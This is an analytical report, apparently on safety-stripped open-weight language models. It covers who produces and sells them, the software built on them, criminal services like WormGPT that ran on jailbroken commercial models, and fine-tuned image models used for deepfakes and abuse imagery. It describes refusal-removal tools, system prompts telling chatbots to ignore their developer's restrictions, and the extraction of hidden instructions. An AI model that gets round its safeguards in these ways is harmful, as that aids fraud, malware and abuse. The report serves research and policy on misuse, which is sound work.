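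Hartford's first complaint was about whose values a model has. The makers of many early open-weight chat models had trained them on answers from ChatGPT, so the models copied its refusals. He thought the refusals reflected American popular culture and a progressive political outlook. He wanted Democrats, Republicans, Christians, Muslims and everyone else to have their own models. He called this "composable alignment", and argued that people need to start with a model without built-in values before they can add their own.

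A reader reasonably objected in the comments that while refusals are fairly easy to find, deciding which answers are biased takes judgement, and Hartford's own bias could replace the one he removed.

Hartford also gives practical reasons. A novelist may need a murderer to speak convincingly, and a model that refuses to write the scene is no use. He defends erotic role-play as a legal use whether or not other people approve of it. Someone may just be curious how a bomb works, which he considers completely different from building one.

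Hartford's last argument is that the model runs on a computer he owns, so it should do what he asks, as his toaster and car do. This is a reasonable case for letting him change his own copy, but a much weaker one for publishing it, because the model then runs on other people's computers, for purposes he can't know. He replies that users are responsible for what they do with the output, as they are with a knife. Whether that is enough depends mostly on how much harm one user could do. Few people would accept that reply for a model that could really help someone make a biological weapon.

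Hartford accepts safety training for public chatbots, writing that it is good for them to resist dangerous questions and that this protects the companies running them. Weidmann, Heretic's author, is more concerned about who holds power. He told NPR, in the article WXXI News carried, that a very small number of companies decide what is acceptable, which creates "a stifling intellectual climate that I do not want to work in". He fears that if only the powerful have unrestricted models, they will keep their position forever. He sees misuse by criminals as a consequence of AI models being tools.

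Removing Chinese political censorship doesn't seem to be a main motive. The Chinese share of the models that people strip, copy and merge did rise from 1% in early 2024 to 55% in the second quarter of 2025, according to 10a Labs, and has stayed between 43% and 51% since. However, 10a Labs thinks producers choose Alibaba's Qwen models mainly because they are so widely used, and several prolific producers still work mostly on Western models. This doesn't rule out a political motive for some people, since an edit meant to stop a Qwen model from refusing might also make it more willing to discuss Taiwan.

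There is less evidence about status as a motive. *The Persuasion Architecture of OBLITERATUS*, a critical blog post about another tool for removing refusals, describes a public leaderboard and messages telling users that they are "co-authoring the science". The post shows how the tool's makers try to motivate people, but not whether they succeed. Money may also play a small part. Hartford asks for donations on his profile, and at least one company has paid him for a model.

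Hartford and Weidmann both defended their work in public, so they may be unusual. Most of the several hundred people who uploaded only one model have not explained why. Many were probably trying out a tool.

### Companies that sell access

Venice.ai is the most developed business that 10a Labs found in this market. It sells access to 144 models, including mainstream ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. It also commissioned Hartford to make an uncensored version of a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model, and claims that this version refuses only 2.2% of requests. Redistributors then made 73 copies of the uncensored model, just as they would with a hobbyist's. Venice's price list also includes a version of GLM 4.7 Flash that somebody stripped with Heretic.

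Abliteration.ai, a start-up in Palo Alto, mainly sells AI models with their refusals removed. In September 2026 it launched a version of GLM-5.3, the open-weight model Z.ai had released the month before. Gizmodo's *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* describes the intended customers as developers annoyed by cautious mainstream models. Many had complained that Anthropic's Fable 5 refused harmless questions about biology and security. The company advertises its model for offensive hacking, red teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) and testing AI agents. A spokesperson told Gizmodo the model won't describe child sexual abuse or self-harm.

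The case for such a service is that defenders need to reproduce what attackers do. Co-founder Devon told TechCrunch that the aim is to let defenders "move as fast as possible", according to SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models*. Some security firms value uncensored models for advanced red teaming, while others prefer to fine-tune existing models themselves. Andrew Yoon, an AI safety specialist, compared abliterated models to sociopaths and predicted that people would use them to cause harm.

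A hosted service also lets people use models that are too large for their own computers. Colin, the clerk with an ordinary computer, could never run GLM-5.3 at home. He can now send requests to a stripped version through a website and pay for what he uses, while the company provides the skill and the equipment.

Unlike a producer who uploads a file, a company that runs the model could watch for abuse. Famesystems' *Startup Strips Refusal Behavior From AI Models and Profits From It* (2026) reports that Abliteration.ai doesn't offer its modified weights for download, so it could block requests or close accounts. It seems to make limited use of this control. On its product page, *OpenAI-Compatible Uncensored LLM API*, the company promises to keep no record of what customers send or receive. Without those records, it could still screen requests as they arrive, but it would struggle to notice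 somebody who spread a harmful project over several weeks. SC Media reports that the company has no robust identity checks yet, although it is working on preventing violence and offers a filter that customers can set up themselves.

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, called it alarming that US companies can sell access to dangerous capabilities without regulation. Governments can regulate these sales more easily than the spread of files, because they can require a company in Palo Alto to check its customers but can't impose such a check on a file on Colin's computer.

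### What people build with the models

Nobody can watch what people type into a model on their own machine, but the software people build around these models is easier to study because much of it is public. 10a Labs searched GitHub and found 1,643 projects that use an uncensored model, recommend one or have one as the default.

General chatbots make up 37% of the projects. Cybersecurity tools and programs for processing documents account for 16% each. Another 92 projects, or about 6%, are for erotic role-play or stories, and the rest include coding tools and specialised programs. 10a Labs classed a quarter of the projects as explicitly malicious and the others as ambiguous, meaning they could serve legitimate or harmful purposes. As with its count of models, software did the sorting and no human checked a sample.

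As the document tools illustrate, builders may want a model without refusals for mundane reasons. A refusal halfway through a batch of medical or legal files could interrupt the whole job. But a project can also start from a popular uncensored model because its builder copied someone else's instructions.

These percentages describe projects, and the mix of uses among people who run the models may be quite different. Someone who wants an erotic story can type the request into a general chatbot, so the 6% probably understates that use. WXXI News reports that several people on X have said they use abliterated models to generate pornography, but a few posts don't show how common this is.

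Most of the projects seem to be small. Together they had about 11,600 stars, an average of seven each, and the erotic ones averaged 3.7. The 109 projects that use one prolific producer's models had 4,264 stars, more than a third of the total. Stars come from programmers who visit the page, so they leave out people who only use the finished program. At least 110 projects connect to the messaging service Telegram, where people can talk to an uncensored model without installing it.

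The builders use only a small part of the available supply of models. Dolphin models are used in 30% of the projects, which 10a Labs attributes mainly to their presence in the Ollama library, from which a program can fetch a model with a single command. The instructions for 43% of the projects mention Ollama, while 14% mention downloading directly from Hugging Face. For someone like Dean, who installs a finished program, the builder's default largely determines which model he gets. People like him may hardly ever get a model that nobody has converted and put somewhere convenient.

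Programmers created about 30 of these projects a month in mid-2024 and between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. The growth began to speed up in mid-2025, several months before Heretic came out, so Heretic didn't start it. 10a Labs thinks the cause was Ollama, which had matured and made models easier to use. The timing and Ollama's prominence in the instructions fit that explanation. But programmers were also building more with AI generally, and 10a Labs doesn't check whether projects that use ordinary models grew just as fast over the same months. If they did, little of the growth would need an explanation specific to uncensored models.

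A scan of the internet gives some idea of how many people run models through Ollama. SentinelOne's *Silent Brothers*, a joint project with Censys, a company that maps internet-connected devices, found 175,000 publicly accessible machines running Ollama in 130 countries over 293 days. A core of 23,000 produced most of the activity. Nearly half of the machines were set up to let the model use tools, for example to run code or contact other systems.

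The scan covers much more than the use of safety-stripped models, since Ollama also runs ordinary ones. It also leaves out every machine that its owner has kept private, which may be most of them. It is relevant mainly because it shows that many models run where neither their developer nor a hosting company supervises them. Because the scanned machines are open to the public, a stranger may be able to use someone else's model and hardware, and so might not even need a good laptop.

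### What happens when an account disappears

The account of one of the three largest redistributors disappeared from Hugging Face, along with its 936 compressed copies. 10a Labs writes that copies of these models persist elsewhere, and concludes that removing a model at its source does little to reduce its availability.

That is plausible, but the case is weaker evidence than it appears. 10a Labs doesn't say whether Hugging Face or the account's owner removed the account. It also doesn't report checking how many of the 936 models people could still find. The account's files were copies of other people's models, so many of the originals were probably still online, and anybody could have compressed them again. A better test would be to look for each of the 936 on other accounts and hubs, and check whether any of the programs that fetched them had stopped working.

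The average of 2.4 copies per original also doesn't reliably show how well a particular model would survive. Redistributors copied one producer's models more than nine times each on average, so some other models must have far fewer copies, perhaps none. If Marta's model has no copies and she deletes it, only people who had already downloaded it will still have it. Takedowns therefore probably work best on models that few people wanted.

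10a Labs calls the redistributors the narrowest point in the supply. If three accounts make half the copies, a hub could in principle do more by acting against them than by pursuing a thousand producers. Five accounts also received 60.6% of the downloads that Sokhansanj recorded. But redistributors may be easy to replace, because the conversion software is free and the largest redistributor already automates much of the process. Sokhansanj mentions an earlier account that was known for its popular compressed models and later became much less active; other people evidently kept the supply going.

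Such a measure would also affect many people who have nothing to do with uncensored models. Closing the account with more than 26,000 conversions would remove tens of thousands of ordinary models to get rid of a few hundred stripped ones. A hub could delete only the stripped ones, but it would have to identify them, and a redistributor could make that harder by leaving words like "uncensored" out of the names.

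The Ollama library might be a more effective place to intervene, because so many programs get their models there with one command. If it removed the Dolphin models, new installations of some of those programs would fail until their builders chose another source. People who already had the files would be unaffected. The failure would inconvenience a programmer but hinder Dean more, because he might not know how to fix the program.

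The tools will probably remain available. GitHub told the Financial Times that it bans material that directly supports unlawful attacks, but allows code that could be used to develop malware, because such code has educational value. Weidmann told NPR that he is working to keep Heretic accessible in case hubs start deleting abliterated models. As long as people can download both the tool and the original model, they can make a new stripped version to replace one that a hub has deleted.

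## Do criminal groups modify models themselves?

Criminal groups mostly don't modify models themselves, as far as anyone has been able to check. When researchers have identified the model beneath a criminal AI service, it was nearly always one that somebody else had made. Sellers often claim otherwise, and some of their claims have turned out to be false. But most of this evidence concerns criminals who advertise, so we can infer very little from it about groups that keep their models to themselves.

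A customer may see the same obliging chatbot in four quite different situations:

- Jailbroken closed model: the seller passes requests to a commercial model, along with a prompt that gets around its refusals.
- Unmodified open model: the seller runs an open-weight model as its developer released it.
- Someone else's safety-stripped model: the seller downloads a model whose refusals a producer has already removed.
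- The criminals' own model: the seller or a colleague changes the weights.

Criminals tamper only in the last of these, and with a tool like Heretic even that may take little skill.

### The underground market in 2023

*Malla* (Lin, Liao and colleagues, 2024) was the first systematic study of this market. The researchers collected 13,353 listings from nine underground marketplaces and forums, up to October 2023, and found 14 AI services that offered to write malicious code, phishing emails or scam websites. They obtained nine of the services, two as free samples and seven by paying. They also paid for WormGPT, FraudGPT and BLACKHATGPT but never received access.

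To identify the models, the team read a service's source code if they had it. Otherwise, they watched its network traffic or read its hosting page. They also trained a classifier to recognise a model from its answers.

| What the service used | Services | Type |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-3.5 | BadGPT, EscapeGPT, XXXGPT | Closed model, jailbroken in at least two cases |
| Jailbreak prompts, apparently for ChatGPT | CodeGPT, MakerGPT | Jailbroken closed model |
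| OpenAI's Davinci-002 or Davinci-003 | DarkGPT, Evil-GPT, WolfGPT | Closed model that refused little |
| Luna AI Llama2 Uncensored | FreedomGPT | Someone else's safety-stripped model |

Eight of the nine services therefore seem to have depended on closed models, and the team reported no sign that any of the sellers had changed a model. The Davinci models don't quite fit the four types. They were older OpenAI models that would write almost anything, so the makers of Evil-GPT and WolfGPT didn't need a jailbreak.

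The team needed the classifier to identify the models behind DarkGPT, EscapeGPT and FreedomGPT. It could choose among only six models, so it would have matched even a new model built by a seller to one of the six. But in all three cases, the result agreed with other clues. For example, FreedomGPT's model was called "Liberty", but the download link led to Luna AI Llama2 Uncensored, which somebody else had published on Hugging Face.

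Sellers had good reasons to use closed models. The Davinci models were better at producing malicious code and phishing material than the two uncensored open models in the study, and a seller who used them didn't have to collect data or train anything. The disadvantage was that OpenAI could withdraw them, which it could not have done with a model the sellers had downloaded. All three services built on the Davinci models stopped working when OpenAI retired both models in January 2024.

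The study also covers 198 free projects on Poe and FlowGPT, two sites where people build chatbots from existing models and their own prompts. All but two used models from OpenAI or Anthropic, and those two used Pygmalion-13B, a version of Llama that others had fine-tuned on sexual material. These projects are weak evidence about tampering, because users of such sites mostly choose from the models on offer, and a criminal with modified weights would have had little reason to go there.

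All of this describes how the market began in 2023, when open-weight models were much weaker than they are now. A seller starting today might choose differently.

### What people sell as WormGPT

The best-known name in this market is WormGPT, which several unrelated sellers have used.

| Version | On sale from | Model underneath | Basis for the identification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Mid-2023 | GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters | Reports that rely largely on its maker |
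| Sold by "xzin0vich" | October 2024 | Mixtral, an open model from Mistral | The chatbot's instructions and answers |
| Sold by "keanu" | February 2025 | Grok, through xAI's paid service | The chatbot's instructions and answers |
| WormGPT 4 | September 2025 | Unknown | None |

The original WormGPT is the most plausible case of a criminal modifying a model. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reports that its creator publicly claimed to have fine-tuned GPT-J on confidential data about malware. A subscription cost €60 to €100 a month, and a private installation cost about €5,000. Other researchers used WormGPT and described its output, but the output couldn't show how its creator had made it.

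EscapeGPT gives a reason to doubt this market's advertisements about GPT-J. In their 2025 study of uncensored models, Lin and colleagues cite its forum advertisement and list it as another service reported to run on GPT-J. But when the 2024 team examined EscapeGPT, they found the name GPT-3.5 in its traffic, and the classifier also identified the model as GPT-3.5, although GPT-J was one of its six options. EscapeGPT's seller may have changed models at some point, but an advertisement would still be poor evidence of what a customer will get.

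If WormGPT's maker did fine-tune GPT-J, he would have been trying to teach it about malware, which is harder than removing safeguards. GPT-J, an early research model, had no safeguards to remove because it was never trained to refuse requests. Nobody has published a comparison with the original GPT-J to show whether any such fine-tuning worked.

WormGPT didn't need to work to make money. *Malla* traced $28,325 in payments to two of its cryptocurrency addresses between 20 July and 12 September 2023. The service had announced its closure on 8 August, after the journalist Brian Krebs identified its creator, so payments seem to have continued for about five weeks after the announcement.

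More is known about the two versions in the middle of the table. In *WormGPT Variants Powered by Grok and Mixtral*, Simonovich (2025) describes how he got access to both for the security company Cato Networks and got the chatbots to output their hidden instructions. Keanu's version named Grok as its model, and its instructions told it to ignore Grok's restrictions. The instructions for xzin0vich's version told it not to answer as the standard Mixtral model would, and its answers included design details that match Mixtral's.

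Simonovich's identifications are probably right, because a seller who charges for a special criminal AI has little reason to plant evidence that it is an ordinary one. They are not certain, because chatbots often make false statements about themselves and a seller could plant a misleading instruction.

Simonovich is less convincing when he says that xzin0vich probably also fine-tuned Mixtral on criminal data. He gives no evidence for this, and elsewhere in the same article he says only that fine-tuning was possible. The instruction is slight evidence against fine-tuning, because a seller would have more use for it if the model still behaved like standard Mixtral. The seller might also have downloaded one of the stripped versions of Mixtral that others had published. The material Simonovich obtained through the chat window is not enough to distinguish these possibilities, so this WormGPT could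 belong to any of the three open-weight types.

WormGPT 4 can't be classified as modified or unmodified. Unit 42 reports that WormGPT 4's makers neither confirm nor deny having modified a model, and the news site CyberScoop describes the underlying model as unknown. Unit 42 observed a product with a website and subscriptions from $50 a month, which wrote a working script for encrypting files when asked. A jailbroken commercial model might have done the same, yet Unit 42 introduces WormGPT 4 as a purpose-built malicious model and an advance on "simple jailbroken models".

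The maker of KawaiiGPT, a free tool that appeared in July 2025, claims to have built its model, and Unit 42 leaves open whether that is true. Unit 42 often had the tool running in under five minutes, which would be quick if it had to download a large model first. The maker also mentioned work involving "Grok / Claude" in a progress report. These details suggest, but don't prove, that KawaiiGPT passes requests to commercial models.

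CyberScoop describes products like WormGPT as usually "cobbled together from open-source models and other toolsets". That may be true of the market as a whole, but of the four versions in the table, one ran on a closed model and the model behind another remains unidentified.

### A "self-hosted" AI that ran on Gemini

In the more recent case of Xanthorox, investigators could compare the advertisement with the product. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Nation-State Hackers Embrace Gemini AI for Malicious Campaigns, Google Finds*, Xanthorox's sellers promised a custom, self-hosted AI that would protect customers' privacy. If that had been true, someone in the criminal market would have been running, and perhaps training, their own model.

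That claim was not true. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (February 2026) reported that Xanthorox relied on jailbroken commercial models connected to freely available software. ITPro's *Google says hacker groups are using Gemini to augment attacks* adds that these models included Google's Gemini and that criminals steal access keys to such services. A stolen key lets a criminal use a leading model at someone else's expense, so there is less reason to buy hardware and modify a weaker one.

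The same Google report describes HONESTCUE, a malicious program that prompts Gemini to write part of its code while it runs. Google suspects that one person or a small group with modest technical skill was testing it. The prompt was ordinary out of context, and Gemini would probably not have treated it as malicious. The developer may therefore not have needed a jailbreak, let alone a modified model.

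Google also caught people trying to copy Gemini's abilities by collecting its answers in bulk, with more than 100,000 prompts in one campaign. Google attributes these attempts to private companies and researchers. Criminals who wanted a capable model of their own might try something similar, because they could use the answers to train another model.

The security company Sophos collected more examples of AI tools advertised on criminal marketplaces in 2026, but it didn't check the sellers' claims. Given the Xanthorox case, a seller's unchecked claim to have built a model is weak evidence.

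### Malicious projects on GitHub

Criminals' own software might be more reliable evidence than their advertisements. 10a Labs linked 1,643 GitHub projects to uncensored models and classified 411 of them as explicitly malicious. It searched specifically for projects connected with such models, so this figure can't show how often criminals prefer uncensored models to jailbroken ones.

The count may also be too high, because the definition covers hacking, fraud, malware and any content that "specifically exploits the absence of safety guardrails". The whole collection contains 257 cybersecurity tools, 9 malware generators and 92 erotic projects. Even if all 358 were malicious, at least 53 of the 411 must be something else.

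In a 2025 study by Lin and colleagues, two security professionals examined 229 GitHub projects that used uncensored models and judged 14 malicious, or about 6%, compared with 25% for 10a Labs. Eleven of the 14 were for role-play and three for storytelling, and none was for hacking. Lin and colleagues label all 14 "not safe for work", which in role-play covers dark and self-harm themes as well as erotic ones. The projects had probably changed somewhat by the time 10a Labs collected its data, but much of the gap must come from different ideas of what counts as malicious. A program that scans a network for weaknesses may belong to a criminal, a student or a company's security staff, and it is often hard to tell which from the code.

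10a Labs reports that the hacking tools in its collection are new software built around models that other people had already modified and redistributed. The tools were offensive because of their prompts, their interfaces and the other programs they could operate. For instance, one GitHub user offers a hacking assistant with 201 stars and a malware generator with 25, both of which run on a Dolphin model. 10a Labs doesn't explain how thoroughly it checked this for all 266 tools, but the pattern makes sense because a builder gains little by removing a model's safeguards when a model without them is available with a single command.

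Exceptions include HitlerGPT, one of the 14 projects that Lin and colleagues judged malicious. Its maker used LoRA to fine-tune a very small open model on Hitler's speeches, books and letters. But the original model had no safeguards to remove, and nothing suggests that a criminal group was involved.

### The companies that do train their own

In the same study, Lin and colleagues also identified 52 commercial web services that ran on uncensored open-weight models. Of these, 37 offered "not safe for work" role-play, and 10 offered help with hacking or malicious code. Some of the businesses had made their own models, but most used models that other people had made. Muah.AI, a role-play service, renamed two Dolphin models, which hid their origin from its customers.

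At least two services trained their own models. DreamGen's are for adult stories and role-play, and WhiteRabbitNeo's are for offensive cybersecurity. Lin and colleagues count both as malicious services, but adult fiction is legal in many places, and WhiteRabbitNeo presents itself as a tool for people who build secure software. Both companies work openly and have published their models on Hugging Face. They show that small businesses can make specialised uncensored models, but not that criminal groups do.

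Their work may still help criminals. Members of underground forums have discussed WhiteRabbitNeo, and anyone can download its models. A criminal who wants a model with extra training in hacking can therefore get one without learning to fine-tune.

Lin and colleagues also searched 16,106 listings from three underground forums and found 32 that involved uncensored models. Twenty promoted an application, and in the other 12, experienced members explained how to set up a private alternative to services like WormGPT. One shared a script for a local chatbot and named several ready-made models to use with it. As Lin and colleagues describe it, the advice was about choosing and running existing models.

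This is useful evidence about what ordinary forum members do, but the team searched for the names of models it had already found on Hugging Face, so it would probably have missed a model that a gang had modified and renamed.

### Where a criminal's own model would show up

Suppose a gang of five fine-tunes an open-weight model on its own material and runs it on a server it controls. The gang doesn't use Gemini, so Google's monitoring can't detect it. It doesn't sell the model, so it advertises nothing on the forums, and it uploads nothing to Hugging Face or GitHub. Investigators might recover a fraudulent email that the model wrote, but they would struggle to tell which model wrote it, or whether a person did.

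This gang would be missing from nearly all the evidence above. The May edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) draws on the company's responses to break-ins, on Gemini and on its own research. The break-in responses and research can reveal an outside model if the malware contacts one, as Google found with a program that Russian state hackers used to query Hugging Face. They are much less likely to reveal a model that criminals use privately to prepare an attack. A company that runs a closed model will mostly find people who misuse that model, so its reports can make closed models seem more dominant among criminals than they are.

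Sellers distort the record in the other direction, because claiming to have built a special model helps them charge for it. Researchers who believed the advertisements would count too many criminal model makers. Most of the services that investigators managed to inspect ran on someone else's model, and this finding is more persuasive because the sellers had a reason to hide it. Modification is probably uncommon among sellers, although the original WormGPT may be an exception and too few services have been examined since 2023 to estimate a rate.

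There is no similar evidence about private groups. They have little need to modify models themselves, since stripped models are free and stolen keys give access to better ones. But they also have reasons to want their own, because a company can close an account or retire a model, and it may keep records that the police can request. Simonovich mentions indications that criminals are recruiting AI experts to build custom models, but he doesn't say what those indications are or whether anyone succeeded. Tools like Heretic are so easy to use that it would be surprising if no criminal had ever removed a model's refusals. It is unknown how many have done so, or whether any have taught a model something useful.

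Better evidence would have to come from the model files. Someone who has a model's weights can check whether they match the developer's release or a published derivative. Police could do this with a seized server. A seizure might not be necessary for WormGPT 4, because its makers offer the full source code for sale, and a buyer could at least see whether the program loads its own model or sends each request to someone else's.

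## What do image models show about offenders who train their own?

Criminals' own language models have rarely been discovered, but people have published tens of thousands of image models fine-tuned to depict others without their consent. An image model produces a picture from a written description. Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff (2025), in *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, date a marked increase in misuse to the release of open image models in 2021 and 2022, which people without technical expertise could also exploit.

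Most offenders who train their own image models are teaching them something new, usually one person's appearance, rather than removing refusals. With language models, teaching something new is generally the harder of the two.

### Models of real people

Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, studied models made to produce deepfakes, which are realistic synthetic pictures of identifiable people. They collected every model that creators had tagged "celebrity" on one large hub for image models. There were 34,439, uploaded between November 2022 and December 2024 and downloaded about 14.9 million times. Creators had labelled 80% of them as LoRA adapters.

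Creators used the word "celebrity" loosely. More than a thousand of the models had an Instagram tag, and one depicted a person with fewer than 10,000 followers there.

The team hand-labelled 15,349 models from two popular families, on this hub and on Hugging Face, using their names and descriptions. About 2,080 were meant to depict a real person, and 96% of those depicted women. None of the descriptions the team examined mentioned consent.

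The number of models meant for sexual images is less clear. Creators tagged 14.5% of the "celebrity" models "sexy" and well under 1% "nude" or "nsfw". Among the models labelled by hand, 257 (about 12%) also had names that pointed to sexual content, usually because the person performs in pornography. These figures are probably too low, because the hub bans sexual depictions of real people, which gives creators a reason to hide a model's purpose. Hawkins and colleagues did not generate any images, for ethical reasons, so they couldn't check what the models produce.

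The "celebrity" models came from 2,804 accounts. Half of the accounts uploaded only one, while a single account uploaded 975. Output is similarly uneven among producers of safety-stripped language models, but there are fewer of these producers, and they average about three models each, compared with twelve for the "celebrity" accounts.

One likely reason is that an image adapter usually depicts one person. A single language model without refusals can serve everyone who wants one, so few producers are needed. But someone who wants pictures of a former partner won't find a model of that person on a hub. They would have to train one, persuade somebody else to, or use a "nudifying" service, which alters an uploaded photograph directly. The study probably misses most cases in which the offender knows the victim, because few people would publish a model of someone they know.

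### What the Internet Watch Foundation has found

The Internet Watch Foundation is a British organisation with legal permission to view child sexual abuse material (CSAM), which it works to have removed from the internet. It first reported in 2023 that offenders were widely using open image models. Its *AI CSAM Report Update* (2024) adds that most of the models offenders fine-tuned were made to depict particular children, usually known abuse victims or famous children. One user had shared links to models of 128 named victims.

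The Internet Watch Foundation's *Harm without limits* (2026) describes a forum where 202 models were available in December 2025, some of them trained to depict identified victims. Comparing this number with the earlier figure can't show growth, because the earlier figure is a count of children, not models, and comes from a different place.

The Internet Watch Foundation's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) reports that the foundation identified 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos of abuse in 2025, 14% more than in 2024. Videos rose from 13 to 3,443, so unless the categories changed, still images must have fallen from roughly 7,000 to about 4,600. But the Free Press Journal's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026) reports 6,310 still images in the first half of 2026, nearly three times the 2025 pace.

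Some of this change may come from how the material was counted. The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* says that its video total depends partly on where its analysts look and what the public reports. In an earlier comparison, the foundation found 2,978 criminal images on one forum in a month of 2023 and 3,512 in a month of 2024, but it had assessed only a selection in the first month and everything in the second. A count of images also can't show how many people made them, or whether any of those people had trained a model.

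In 2024 the foundation named technical skill and computer hardware as barriers that might partly explain why such images had not spread further. Its analysts saw newcomers on forums asking for tutorials and step-by-step help. By 2026 it wrote that production had shifted from "technical specialists to ordinary users". This claim is plausible, and few outsiders see as much of these forums as the analysts do, but it is their judgement and not the result of a survey of offenders. A request for a tutorial also doesn't show that the person who asked succeeded.

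Prosecutions could settle the question if a court heard what a defendant had trained and how much help he had needed. The cases the foundation recounts don't include that evidence. In South Korea, teenagers made up more than 80% of those arrested over a wave of sexual deepfakes in 2024. In a Spanish case, 20 girls came forward as victims of nudifying apps, and 11 boys were involved in making or sharing the pictures. These cases suggest that making an abusive image takes little skill, but using a nudifying app doesn't involve training a model.

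### Why the skill barrier fell here first

An image model can already generate people in general, so to depict a particular person it only has to learn one appearance, which a small adapter can store. According to the creators' descriptions and online tutorials that Hawkins and colleagues reviewed, the training can take a few dozen photographs or fewer, a high-end consumer graphics card and well under an hour. The Internet Watch Foundation gives similar figures for models of children.

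None of these figures comes from a test on beginners. Tutorial writers tend to describe the attempt that worked and have some reason to make it sound quick. Hawkins and colleagues also write that a consumer laptop is enough, but this probably understates the hardware needed, since most laptops lack a graphics processor of the size they mention.

The training data is also easy to get. Anyone can recognise a suitable photograph of a public figure, whereas choosing good material on virology requires a virologist's expertise.

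Much of the teaching came from people with no harmful aim. Artists, advertisers and hobbyists fine-tune image models to get a consistent style or character, and offenders can learn from the scores of public tutorials made for these users. Offenders also teach one another. The foundation has seen them exchange training data and finished models in closed communities, where some discussions attracted tens of thousands of views. It has also seen sellers advertise courses.

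Better base models seem to have helped too. Uploads of "celebrity" models jumped in August 2024, the month a company released a new family of open image models that was easier to customise. By that December, 44% of the new adapters for this family on the hub were made to depict real people. Hawkins and colleagues could not separate the effect of the release from a general growth in interest.

Offenders may soon have less need to train models. As early as 2024, some claimed to be using recent base models without fine-tuning. In 2026 the foundation reported that single applications now combine previously separate tools, so users need no technical expertise. On the working scale, people who use these applications would be end users, not tool users. Abuse could therefore rise even if fewer offenders train their own models. Open-weight models would probably remain important, because some offender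 forums ban members who try to use hosted services, which might identify them.

### How far does the comparison with language models go?

| | Image model of a particular person | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Training material | A few dozen photographs | A few hundred prompts to remove refusals; far more, and more specialised, text to teach a missing subject |
| Who can judge the result | Anyone who can see it | For a technical subject, an expert or a reliable test |
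| Whom one model serves | People who want pictures of that person | Anyone who wants a model that doesn't refuse |
| What the user must still do to cause harm | Little or nothing, since the picture is itself harmful | Often a great deal, since the answer has to work in practice |

The comparison fails most seriously because images are easier to judge. A person who trains an image adapter can see at a glance whether a picture looks right. If it doesn't, they can change something and try again without understanding what went wrong, so persistence makes up for a lack of skill. Colin couldn't check his laboratory model this way, so twenty more attempts wouldn't help him.

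Image models are good evidence that people without much training can learn to fine-tune when they can judge the results by looking at them, but they do little to show that the same people could teach a language model to help with a weapon.

Image models are a better guide to uses of language models where an ordinary reader can judge the output, such as sexual role-play, propaganda in a particular voice or a convincing scam message. HitlerGPT, a small model that somebody fine-tuned on Hitler's speeches and books, is an example. The Internet Watch Foundation has also seen anecdotal evidence of offenders exchanging models and advice for chatbots that imitate conversations with children. Hacking falls somewhere between images and chemistry, since a program can often check the output.

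The last row of the table bears on how much harm a weak attacker can do. A mediocre model of a real person can still humiliate her, and an image of an abused child adds to the harm however crude it is. But mediocre instructions for making a toxin may fail. A defender who cares about images therefore has to worry about even the least skilled attackers.

### What hubs and lawmakers have done

Developers of open image models have added filters for unsafe content. Offenders on the forums the foundation monitored dismissed these filters, and one boasted that enough fine-tuning would override any safety training. The boast is not test evidence, but Hawkins and colleagues also expect filters and cleaner training data to have limited effect because fine-tuning is so easy.

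Hubs can refuse to host these models. In December 2024, Hugging Face's rules already forbade content published without the consent of the people it represents, yet Hawkins and colleagues found 197 models of real people there, and 1,884 on the image hub in the same sample. The image hub's rules covered the pictures shown on its pages, not what a model could produce once downloaded, so it generally let models of real people stay.

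The same hub banned photorealistic depictions of minors outright, and the researchers found no model designed to produce them. The hub also reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models optimised for child sexual abuse material, and removing about five to ten a month that had got through. This is fairly good evidence that a hub can keep a category of model off its pages if it tries. But people who make such models also risk prison, which gives them another reason to avoid a public site. The models also circulate on forums monitored by the Internet Watch Foundation, so the ban mainly keeps them from people who wouldn't look elsewhere.

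Cutting off creators' income would probably achieve little. Users of the hub can tip creators with tokens, but tips for all the "celebrity" models totaled about $1,500. Payment companies have more leverage over the hub, because it can't sell tokens without them.

Lawmakers have begun to outlaw the models as well as the images. In July 2024, models fine-tuned on images of abuse victims were still legal in the UK. The government announced a new offence in February 2025, and the Free Press Journal reports that it is now a crime to adapt a model to create abuse material or to distribute such a model. Developing one carries up to five years in prison. As of March 2026, the United States had no federal law specifically against these models, although making an AI-generated abuse image of a real child was already a crime there. The European Union was negotiating a directive that would criminalise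 creating, fine-tuning or possessing such models.

When Hawkins and colleagues wrote in early 2025, laws on sexual deepfakes of adults mostly covered sharing the images. South Korea has gone further and made it a crime to possess or view them.

Nobody has shown that any of these laws has reduced the number of models. The foundation counts material from anywhere in the world, so the rise in images in 2026 doesn't show that the British offence has failed. The clearest effect so far has been on businesses. In April 2024 the British government promised to criminalise the creation of sexual deepfakes, and by the foundation's account two of the largest nudifying services then became unavailable in the UK. This happened even though the promised law lapsed when an election was called.

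A similar offence would be hard to write for language models whose safeguards have been removed. A model trained to produce child sexual abuse images has practically no innocent use, so a ban on possessing one affects few people who mean no harm. But a ban on possessing a language model that doesn't refuse requests would also cover novelists, security staff and people who process medical records.

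## Do violent extremists and state programmes modify open models?

Investigators have found many violent extremists using ordinary chatbots and almost none using a model with altered weights. Researchers linked to China's military have described fine-tuning one of Meta's Llama models, though that model may not have had any safeguards to remove. Extremists and states need separate treatment. Most extremists have little technical skill, and many are eventually caught with phones and laptops that investigators can examine. A state can hire the skill it lacks and seldom has to let outsiders examine its computers.

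### What stripped models will tell a terrorist

Tech Against Terrorism, a non-profit based in London, has run the most systematic tests. Its *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026) summarises a pilot, published in July, in which the group graded almost 2,500 responses from 27 models. Most of the models were open-weight, and two were safety-stripped versions that other people had published. Each prompt was a single question in English, with no jailbreak and no second attempt after a refusal. The group counted a response as "usable uplift" if it gave more help than a person could easily find by searching the web.

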